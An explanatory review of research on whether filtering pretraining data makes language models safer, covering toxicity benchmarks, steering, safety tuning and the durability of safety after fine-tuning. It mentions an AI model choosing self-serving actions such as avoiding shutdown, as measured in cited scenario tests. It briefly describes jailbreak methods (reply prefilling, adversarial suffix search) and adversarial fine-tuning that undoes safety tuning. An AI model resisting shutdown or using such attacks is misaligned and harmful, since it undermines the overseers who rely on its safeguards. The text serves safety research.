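# How the choice of evaluation decides whether filtering training data makes language models safer

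## What does a filtering study compare, and what counts as a gain?

Pretraining data filtering removes toxic, harmful or dangerous text from the data a language model first trains on. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During *pretraining*, the model trains on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *weights*, or parameters) to improve its predictions. The result is a *base model*, which continues whatever text it is given but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Developers then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, using example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers.

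The training stages differ greatly in size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens before post-training. They then trained the models on 2.15 million example conversations, which totalled about 4 billion tokens. Only about 150,000 of those conversations dealt with safety.

Those 150,000 are an instance of *safety tuning*, which is further training (fine-tuning) on harmful requests paired with refusals or safe answers. Safety tuning is a form of *post-training correction*, which covers anything a developer applies after pretraining to reduce unsafe output. A developer can also write a standing prompt that tells the model to be respectful, steer the model by shifting its internal activations while it generates text, or suppress particular knowledge. All of these methods work on a model that has already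 trained on the bad material. Filtering removes that material before pretraining, with the aim of making the finished model safer and reducing the correction it needs. These are separate aims, and whether filtering achieves either depends a good deal on the test.

### How a filter works, and what it removes

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness, dropped the documents that scored above a threshold, and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also removes more harmless text. The researchers aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an over-aggressive filter did the most damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

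Filters have to process hundreds of millions of documents, so the need to limit computing shapes their design. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, began with a simple search for listed keywords. About 92% of documents contained too few keywords to need further review, and a small classifier could check the rest using less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. Their stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored each document from 0 (safest) to 5 with two classifiers and kept the worse score, to miss as little unsafe text as possible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes classifiers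 that assess single tokens instead of whole documents.

A classifier that does well on labelled samples may still make a poor filter, so the only way to learn what a filter does to a model is to train one on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier was a large model given written instructions on what to flag. When they added it as a second check behind a smaller, fine-tuned classifier, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly *higher* on weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used to grade the classifiers.

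Filters have two different targets. Some remove text that shows bad behavior, such as abuse or cheerful compliance with a harmful request. These filters address a *propensity*, a tendency to behave in some way. Tice and colleagues measured propensities with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering an AI system one acceptable action and one that would serve its own ends, such as avoiding shutdown. Choosing between the two takes no specialist knowledge.

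Other filters remove text that contains *hazardous knowledge*, meaning precise facts that could help someone cause serious harm. Researchers test for this knowledge indirectly, by asking models about *proxy knowledge*, harmless facts from related subjects. In biology they usually use WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote for this purpose on subjects such as virology and laboratory technique.

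Regulators make a similar distinction. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI calls for developers to examine a model's propensities as a source of risk, in addition to its capabilities. The distinction matters for filtering because models plausibly acquire capabilities and propensities in different ways. Rudeness is common on the web and takes no expertise to produce, while a particular laboratory fact may appear in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering can durably remove the fact but not the rudeness. Many tests don't separate knowledge from propensities. For example, a model may try to comply with a request for weapon instructions but produce nonsense, which is a bad result for its propensities and a reassuring one for its knowledge.

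### The matched pair

Researchers can't tell what a filter did by looking at the filtered model alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial model whose developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text. They also trained a separate "teacher" model on safety data and merged its behaviour into the final model. If Beam is well behaved, either step could be the reason. Other developers' accounts offer little help. O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading companies mention filtering, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it judged the outcome.

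A filtering study needs a *matched pair*, two models trained alike except that one had its pretraining data filtered. Both should train on the same amount of data, because filtering leaves less text and a model may get worse at everything simply because it saw less. Chen and colleagues drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered model for slightly more than one pass through its smaller dataset, so that both models trained on 550 billion tokens.

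Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They held the clean text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25% of the total. The models with more 4chan text therefore trained on more text overall, from 20.1 billion tokens at 0% to 25.7 billion at 25%. This design works well for measuring what toxic text adds, but a little less well for measuring what happens when a developer replaces it with other text.

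Some comparisons that look like matched pairs differ in more than filtering. Maini and colleagues trained their model, SafeLM, on filtered data, but also on harmful pages rewritten as educational ones, invented dialogues in which an assistant refuses, moral lessons, and warning tags. Together these methods cut the rate of harmful answers from 38.8% to 8.4%. That drop can't be credited to filtering, because training on only the safest-rated documents raised the rate to 43.8%. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later compared SafeLM with its own baseline, but that baseline's pretraining text had also been filtered for quality and safety, and its post-training data was different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering either.

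Training matched pairs takes a lot of compute, which partly explains why there are so few and why the models are small. A single run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. They reused the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained, comparing it with a second filtered model. The public evidence comes mostly from models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, often with one run per condition, so small differences are somewhat suspect.

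### Three meanings of "less correction"

Even if the pair is well matched, the claim that the filtered model "needs less post-training correction" could mean at least three things.

A gain could mean a *safer start*, where the filtered base model behaves better or has learned less that is dangerous, before any correction. Tice and colleagues give a clear example. They filtered out most discussion of AI systems, on the theory that models learn to behave badly from stories about AI behaving badly. The filtered base model chose the self-serving action in 31% of scenarios, compared with 45% for the unfiltered one. On a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, the figures were 22% and 40%.

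A gain could mean a *lighter correction*, where the filtered model becomes as safe as the unfiltered one with fewer refusal examples, weaker steering, or less damage to its general abilities. In practice, researchers usually give both models the same treatment and see which ends up safer.

A gain could also be a *longer-lasting correction*, meaning that once both models are safe, the filtered one stays safe longer when somebody trains it further or attacks it.

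A safer start guarantees neither of the others. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, before any correction | 30% | 50% |
| Refusal examples needed to bring that down to 5% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests answered after later training on mathematics | 25% | 10% |

The filtered model starts out much safer, but it needs four times as many examples as the unfiltered model to reach 5%, and it loses more of its safety when a customer fine-tunes it for an unrelated purpose. If it needed only 500 examples instead of 4,000, it would also need less correction than the unfiltered model, but it would still do worse in the last row. These results are consistent because the first row describes the model's behavior before any of this training, while the other two depend on how it responds to training.

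This pattern appeared in the toxic-data experiment by Li and colleagues. The model trained only on clean text started with a toxicity score of 41.4, compared with 49.5 for the model trained on data with 10% toxic text. After the same weak steering, the scores were 36.3 and 16.3, respectively.

Whether a safety gain lasts through later training needs a separate test, which some researchers now run routinely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports how often models give in to harmful requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *No Safe Dose* (2026), on image generators, found that later fine-tuning on exclusively safe data raised the rate of unsafe pictures in every condition, however clean the original training set was. The size of the effect may differ in language models, but the result is reason enough not to assume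 that a model that starts out safer will stay safer after further training.

Which meaning matters most depends on how a company releases its model. A company that serves the model only through its own website can correct it again later, so it may care mainly about the size of the correction. A company that publishes the weights for anyone to download has to care about how long the correction lasts, because it cannot recall the copies.

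### What the tester may change

Safety tests differ in how much freedom they give the tester, and the following sections cover them roughly in order of that freedom.

At one end of the range, the tester changes nothing and records the model's response to a benchmark question or a plainly worded harmful request. A base model is hard to test this way because it does not reliably respond to a request as an instruction, so Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts for the model to continue.

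A tester who controls the prompt can disguise the request, include worked examples, or run a program that searches for a string of characters that gets the model to comply. He may also write the first words of the reply ("Sure, here is") and let the model continue. People usually call these techniques jailbreaks. A tester who controls the wider conversation and its documents can steer the model over many turns or supply the facts that the filter removed. An *open-book test* puts a passage containing the answer in the prompt; a *closed-book test* omits the passage.

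Users have the most freedom when they can change the model's weights. *Benign fine-tuning* is further training on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, with no intent to weaken safety. *Adversarial fine-tuning* uses harmful or hazardous data to bring back the unwanted behaviour or knowledge. Both require either downloading the weights or using a developer's paid fine-tuning service.

*Beyond Safe Data*, by Li and colleagues, uses a similar progression, from direct requests through doctored prompts to fine-tuning, and ranks these attacks from easier to harder to defend against. That ranking seems right for safety tuning, but filtered models need not follow it, since giving the tester more freedom does not always make an attack harder to resist. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, yet did well on biothreat questions once they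 were given the relevant passage.

### Reading the scores

The usual measure of propensities is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a response judged unsafe. A lower rate is safer, but the rate depends heavily on how responses are judged. Li and colleagues, in the same study, judge replies both by searching for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and by asking another language model whether the reply actually tends to comply. A rambling answer that neither refuses nor helps counts as a successful attack under the first method but probably not under the second. ASRs from different studies should therefore be compared only if the requests and the judging were the same.

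For knowledge the measure is mostly accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the figure to hold it against is the *chance level*, the score that guessing would earn: 25% with four options. Chen and colleagues report that filtering lowered accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. That looks like very little. They subtract the chance level from both figures and compare what is left:

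(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which is the "33%" in their summary. The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model's advantage was small to begin with. And 25% is the right baseline only if the questions contain no clues to the correct answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio.

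A test can also have a *floor effect*, where all the models score near zero and real differences between them don't show. This often happens when safety-tuned models are tested with direct requests. When Li and colleagues tested SafeLM, their own model and their baseline this way, all three had an ASR close to zero, but the models' results differed once the researchers manipulated the prompts or fine-tuned the weights. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is the 25% expected from guessing, and two models that both score 25% may still differ in how quickly they would learn the missing material.

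## Do filtered models write less toxic text?

Toxicity-prompt tests give a model the beginning of a passage and measure how abusive its continuation is. They measure what a model tends to write, and they work well on base models. Filtered models write less toxic text than unfiltered ones when neither has been corrected. After correction, the filtered models can be the more toxic ones, though how far to trust that result depends partly on how the tests are scored.

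### How the tests work

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a widely used set of prompts from 100,000 sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxicity is rare in ordinary text, so they scored sentences for it and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic, and 77,000 are not.

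The model being tested writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, choosing tokens partly at random so that the continuations differ. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores each continuation from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The score estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

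Two figures summarise the scores. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Suppose 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and one scores 0.8. The prompt's maximum is 0.8, and it counts towards the toxicity probability, although the other 24 continuations were harmless.

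GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a toxicity probability of 88% on the toxic prompts and 48% on the others. The second figure sounds alarming, but 25 attempts give a model many chances to fail. If every continuation had the same chance *p* of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^25

and a *p* of only 2.6% would produce 48%. In practice prompts differ a lot. Gehman and colleagues found 327 that drew at least one continuation scoring 0.9 from every model they tried, including the ones they had tried to detoxify.

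ToxiGen, which Hartvigsen and colleagues released in 2022, is a set of machine-written statements, some benign and some hateful. The hateful ones target 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and people with disabilities, and many contain no slurs. Researchers either ask a model whether a statement is toxic, which tests recognition, or let the model continue the statement and score what it writes for toxicity. Filtering can make a model's continuations less toxic while making the model worse at recognizing toxic statements.

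### Filtering before any correction

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared four models of 1.4 billion parameters. They trained one on all of C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages, and the others on C4 after removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. All four trained for the same number of steps. The last two columns give the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts.

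| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Scores above 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Scores above 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Scores above 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Removing the worst 15% of documents gave more than half of the improvement. The strictest filter lowered the toxicity probability further, but it removed more than three quarters of the documents, nearly all of them harmless.

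In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on either C4 or the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, academic papers and code. They combined RealToxicityPrompts with prompts about gender, race and religion, and reported the average change compared with a model trained on the full dataset. Removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.3 reduced toxic generation by 52% on C4 and 31% on the Pile. About 60% of the documents in each dataset remained.

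The filtered models also became worse at recognising toxicity. Longpre and colleagues measured this after fine-tuning each model on the detection task, which gave it a chance to learn what it had missed in pretraining. Even so, with the strictest filter on C4, detection fell by 5.2% on average. Most of that fall came from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to fool classifiers, where accuracy in the hardest round dropped from 84.2% to 75.6%. On ToxiGen it dropped by less than a point. When the researchers instead removed the *least* toxic 8% of C4, detection improved by 1.4% and toxic generation rose by 15.6%.

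A filter that doesn't target toxicity can make a model more toxic. Many developers remove low-quality web text with a classifier that favours pages resembling Wikipedia and books. Longpre and colleagues found that this quality filter raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%. Books may partly explain this, since they were the most profane and sexually explicit part of the Pile and also ranked among the highest in quality. But removing the highest-quality text raised toxic generation by a similar 9.7%, which the researchers could not explain with a single measure of quality. Readers therefore learn little about toxicity from a report that a developer "filtered" its data unless they know what the filter was for.

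Toxicity filtering also makes models worse at predicting real text in general. This is usually measured by *loss*, where a higher loss means worse predictions. In the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, the strictest filter raised the loss to about that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and 34% on the most toxic ones, so the model had mostly become worse at predicting abuse, which is roughly the purpose of the filter. However, loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in the comparison dialect, and more on text about actresses than on text about male actors.

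### What the automatic scores miss

Both studies used Perspective to choose the training data and again to grade the models, so lower toxicity scores could just mean that the models had learned to avoid text that Perspective rates as toxic. Welbl and colleagues therefore had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. They oversampled high-scoring continuations and weighted the results to compensate.

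Human raters agreed with Perspective about which models were less toxic, but they found far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 toxic than the scores implied. This gap widened as detoxification became stronger, and after the strongest measures, most high-scoring continuations were false positives. Among the strictest-filter model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

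This is roughly what we should expect when a model writes less real abuse, because the classifier's mistakes then make up a larger share of what it flags. The automatic scores therefore probably understate how much the strictest filter helped. Below a certain level, a further drop in the score may only mean that the model has stopped mentioning gay people.

The test's format also causes errors. Twenty tokens are often too few to judge a passage, and cutting a passage off in the middle of a word can leave "ass" at the end, which the classifier scores as toxic. Welbl and colleagues got similar overall results from longer samples that ended with a complete sentence, and the classifier's scores for these agreed better with the raters. In addition, Perspective was trained on online comments, so text by a language model is outside the range of its training data. Gehman and colleagues agreed with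 its ratings on 88 of 100 web documents and 80 of 100 passages by GPT-2.

Automatic toxicity scores can be misleading when prompts are in different dialects. With tweets in African-American English as prompts, the model with the strictest filter had an automatic toxicity probability of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the comparison dialect. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error, so the gap in the automatic scores came mostly from the classifier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that a filter based on the same classifier removes more of this dialect from the training data, and that a test based on it cannot detect the loss.

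The scores also change over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without announcing it. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). They also rescored the stored output of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Perspective scores from 2020 and 2023 are therefore not comparable, even on the same test.

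Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Among 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues counted 29 that filtered pretraining data with it and 61 that evaluated language models with it. They have published its scores for 5.9 million passages as a fixed record, but nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective after it closes. They found no replacement with both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. Anyone who repeats one of these experiments in 2027 will have to use a different classifier, and will need the original models' output to make a proper comparison.

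None of this invalidates comparisons within a study, since the same version of the classifier presumably scored both models. The finding is well supported for uncorrected models. Two groups, using two datasets, found effects in the same direction, and human readers' judgments agreed in one of the studies.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Longpre's group had found that models trained on filtered data were worse at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues reasoned from this that if training on more toxic text makes a model better at recognising toxicity, developers may find it easier to steer that model away from toxicity afterwards.

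The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4 and 4chan posts, raising the 4chan share in steps of five percentage points up to 25%. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points. They deliberately set the maximum too high so that the best proportion would fall within the range.

The theory behind the experiment concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often treat a concept, or *feature*, as a direction in the space of the model's internal activations. A model has to store more features than this space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Pushing the activations along one direction then also moves them along others. Li and colleagues define the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

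E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. A feature has an entanglement of 0 if it is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The measure uses the absolute value because two features that point in opposite directions interfere with each other as much as two that point in the same direction. Three features spread as evenly as possible in a plane, for example, lie on lines 60 degrees apart, so each has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If two of them move closer together, their entanglement rises, while the third's can fall.

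To see whether the amount of data affects entanglement, the researchers trained tiny models on artificial sequences. These models had 12 features to store in 4 dimensions, and with that many features the average entanglement cannot go below

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

In the trained models it was about 0.8. A feature that rarely appeared in the data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples of it. By analogy, a model that has seen little abuse may store toxicity in a direction shared with unrelated concepts, so steering against toxicity would damage those concepts too.

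The researchers used *probes* instead of measuring entanglement in Olmo-1B. A probe is a simple linear classifier that labels text as toxic or benign using only the activations in one part of the model. They used 8,960 statements from ToxiGen to fit a probe to each attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text. Probes on the 25% model were on average about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model, a small but statistically clear difference. The 25% model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which is more useful because steering relies on only the best heads.

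A probe can separate toxic from benign text well even when the direction it uses is still entangled with something else. When the researchers listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the 4chan model's list contained more insults, such as "stupid", but also "Jew" and "Jews". The clean model's list included "Gay". In both models, the direction seems to mix abuse with the people who are often its targets.

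### What happens under correction

The main correction in the study is *inference-time intervention*, a form of steering. It uses probes to find the 30 attention heads that best distinguish toxic from benign text, then shifts their activations towards the benign side while the model writes, without changing the weights. The developer chooses the size of the shift. A larger shift suppresses more toxicity but disturbs the model's other abilities more.

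The researchers tested each model on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored the continuations with Perspective, here on a scale from 0 to 100, and measured each model's loss on ordinary web text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text, the proportion that gave the lowest toxicity under steering.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
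|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Standing prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
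| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the clean model is less toxic on both tests, as in the earlier studies, but it is more toxic in every other row. Comparing the steered toxic-data model with the *uncorrected* clean model exaggerates the effect of the training data. On RealToxicityPrompts, those models score 20.09 and 31.15, a gap of 11 points, but the gap is less than 5 points when both models receive the same weak steering. On ToxiGen, the gap under weak steering is 20 points.

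Even at the same steering strength, the comparison is not quite fair, because steering raises the toxic-data model's loss more. Medium steering raises loss by 0.12 for the clean model and 0.23 for the toxic-data model, and strong steering raises it by 0.28 and 0.61. In the usual units, an increase of 0.61 means the model gives the correct next token a little over half the probability it gave before. The toxic-data model's toxicity score of 2.63 under strong steering is therefore less impressive than it looks, since Perspective doesn't penalise incoherent text and the study reports no human ratings of the output.

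Comparing the models at a similar loss makes more sense. The toxic-data model with medium steering has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the toxic-data model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). With light steering, the toxic-data model scores about 20 on RealToxicityPrompts at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reaches a similar score at a higher loss of 2.72.

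The results on the two tests may differ because Li and colleagues fitted their probes on ToxiGen. The steering appears to have used those probes, which would have helped it more on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts. The RealToxicityPrompts results are therefore more reliable, and in them the advantage of toxic data under steering is modest and disappears when the steering is heavy.

The other corrections do not depend on probes, and two of them give better evidence for the reversal. The standing prompt barely changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, but it nearly halved the toxic-data model's score without increasing loss. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The comparison is fair here because DPO raised both models' loss by 0.11. After DPO, the toxic-data model scored 13.02, compared with 29.67 for the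 clean model. The effect was already visible with 5% toxic text, where the score after DPO was 19.85.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, made much less difference. The toxic-data model ended up about two points better on each test, which could easily be noise in a study with two training runs per mixture. The fine-tuning data was mainly general instructions and programming, with nothing aimed specifically at toxicity, so unsurprisingly both models ended up nearly as toxic as the clean model had been at the start.

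Li and colleagues also compared their approach with labelling, which keeps toxic text but marks it. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes two versions, one that puts a toxicity score before each passage and one that puts a sentence in plain English there. After training, the developer puts the label for non-toxic text before every prompt. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the two kinds of label brought RealToxicityPrompts scores to 28.32 and 30.09, and ToxiGen scores to 22.02 and 18.99. Weak steering of the toxic-data model did better than both and had a lower loss. Their claim that their approach outperforms all the baselines holds only if the steered clean models don't count as baselines, since strong steering of the clean model gave a lower score on RealToxicityPrompts.

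### How far the reversal extends

Li and colleagues call their result "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data. That seems too strong for one experiment on a model with a billion parameters, about 20 billion tokens of clean text and a single source of abuse. They say entanglement depends on how many features a model has to fit into how many dimensions. A larger model has more dimensions but also learns more features, so the theory doesn't predict whether the effect would grow or shrink. They advise developers to find the right proportion of toxic data by experiment and don't claim that 10% would suit other models.

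The extra text is less of a concern than it first appears, because the 10% model's loss on ordinary text was slightly higher than the clean model's, so the additional tokens had not made it a better model in general. The researchers also compared models trained on equal numbers of tokens using MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. Accuracy was 31.2% with no toxic text and peaked at 32.8% with 20% toxic text. Toxic text did no obvious harm to general knowledge, and it's hard to say that it helped. These tests used uncorrected models, so they don't show how much knowledge models keep after steering.

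The use of 4chan matters more, because nearly all the abuse in the training data came from that one forum, which has its own slang and format, while the clean text came from elsewhere. A model can learn a single direction that separates 4chan posts from everything else, and steering may work partly by pushing the model away from the forum's style. The abuse that a filter must find in ordinary web text is scattered through comment sections, news reports and novels, so it has no single style to separate it from the rest. The probe results weaken this objection somewhat, since the 4chan model was also better at telling toxic from harmless statements in ToxiGen, which are machine-written and don't look like forum posts. An experiment that added the same amount of abuse from many sources would settle how much the results depend on 4chan's style.

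Clearer concepts are also an incomplete explanation. Models kept getting better at recognizing toxicity as the share of toxic text in their training data rose to 25%, but the steered models were least toxic at 10%. Beyond that they got worse, though they stayed better than the clean model. If a clearer concept of toxicity were all that mattered, the 25% model should have been the easiest to correct. Perhaps a model's tendency to write abuse eventually grows faster than the developer's ability to suppress it.

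A comparison in the older experiment by Welbl and colleagues points the other way. They applied two corrections to their unfiltered model and to the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. The first was PPLM, a steering method. Like inference-time intervention, it uses a linear classifier to shift the model's activations away from toxicity. The second generated up to four continuations and kept one that a separate classifier rated as harmless, or the least toxic if none passed. The table gives toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts, with a smaller sample of prompts for PPLM.

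| Correction | Toxic prompts, unfiltered | Toxic prompts, filtered | Non-toxic prompts, unfiltered | Non-toxic prompts, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| PPLM steering | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Choosing among continuations | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The filtered model remained less toxic than the unfiltered one under both corrections. Steering reduced both models' scores by about a tenth on toxic prompts and a little under half on the others. Filtering did weaken recognition of toxic text, as the theory of Li and colleagues would predict. The classifier that PPLM uses had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms) of 0.73 on the filtered model and 0.78 on the unfiltered one. But this didn't make the filtered model noticeably harder to steer. The table also shows that choosing among continuations, which requires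 no new pretraining, made the unfiltered model less toxic than the filtered model was without correction.

Both experiments start from C4, which Welbl and colleagues use as the unfiltered data and Li and colleagues as the clean data. This helps reconcile their results. Perspective classifies only 0.6% of C4's documents as toxic, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training data. Welbl's group made an already clean dataset cleaner, and the gain remained after correction. Li's group added a large block of concentrated abuse to the same kind of data, and several corrections then worked better. Neither group tested the choice that a developer with a toxicity filter faces, which would mean training one model on ordinary web text with a few per cent of scattered abuse and another on the same text without the abuse, then correcting both.

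## Why does the gain vanish after safety tuning and return after further training?

Toxicity prompts measure how abusively a model writes when nobody has asked it for anything in particular, while harmful requests measure whether it complies. Maini and colleagues tested one family of models with harmful requests right after pretraining, after safety tuning, and after further training on school mathematics. SafeLM, their safety-pretrained model, did much better than a standard model after pretraining, about the same after safety tuning, and much better again after the mathematics training.

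The gap closes after safety tuning because every model has learned to refuse nearly all the test requests. It reopens because the mathematics training undoes much of that tuning. But SafeLM's advantage doesn't come from filtering, which on its own gave a slightly worse result than no filtering.

### How SafeLM is built

SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters. Its training text combined FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for their educational value, with programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text.

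Maini and colleagues scored web pages for safety from 0 to 5. A score of 0 means a page suits any audience, including children. A mild swear word or a passing mention of alcohol gets a 1, and casual financial or medical advice gets a 2. Stereotypes and non-graphic sexual content get a 3, slurs and detailed references to illegal activities a 4, and violent threats or instructions for crimes a 5. Many pages that score above 0 are therefore harmless, and the pair of classifiers the researchers chose also tended to mark safe pages as unsafe. A smaller model they tried gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, with illegal activity as the stated reason.

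They replaced the unsafe pages with three kinds of new text:

- **Rephrased pages.** A language model rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters, conversations and other lessons, keeping the facts and explaining why the subject is sensitive. For example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. This produced more than 100 billion tokens.
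- **Refusal dialogues.** Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why, and suggests an alternative where there is one.
- **Moral education.** The researchers then turned those dialogues into articles that teach the same lesson without the conversation.

The full version of SafeLM also uses *harmfulness tags*. The researchers inserted a special warning token at about 5% of positions in unsafe text, chosen at random, and never in safe text. Because the model is trained to predict this token like any other, it learns to predict it where the text is harmful. The tagged version therefore apparently trains on some unsafe text in its original form, apart from the tags.

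The tags become useful when the model writes. Ordinary *beam search* keeps several drafts of a reply, extends each by a token, and keeps the most probable ones. The researchers' version, SafeBeam, also checks at each step how likely the warning token is to come next in each draft. It discards the half of the drafts where that token is most likely, then keeps the most probable of the rest. If the warning token's probabilities in four drafts are 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%, SafeBeam discards the last two, however fluent they are. Because it always discards half, it drops some harmless drafts when all of them are harmless and keeps some harmful ones when all of them are harmful.

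SafeBeam acts on a finished model, which makes it a post-training correction, although it only works if the model has learned the tags.

### The same models at three stages

At the first stage, the researchers rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts and gave them to the base models to complete. A request for a guide to shoplifting, for example, could become the first line of such a guide. At the later stages, they used harmful requests in their ordinary form, from four public collections: HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench.

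A language model judged the answers, with instructions to count an attack as successful only if the answer was clearly harmful. Vague or very short answers did not count, so a tested model could get a low ASR by refusing, rambling, or stopping early.

The table gives the ASR at each stage. Both the standard model and the model in the middle column generated their answers with ordinary sampling.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
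|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

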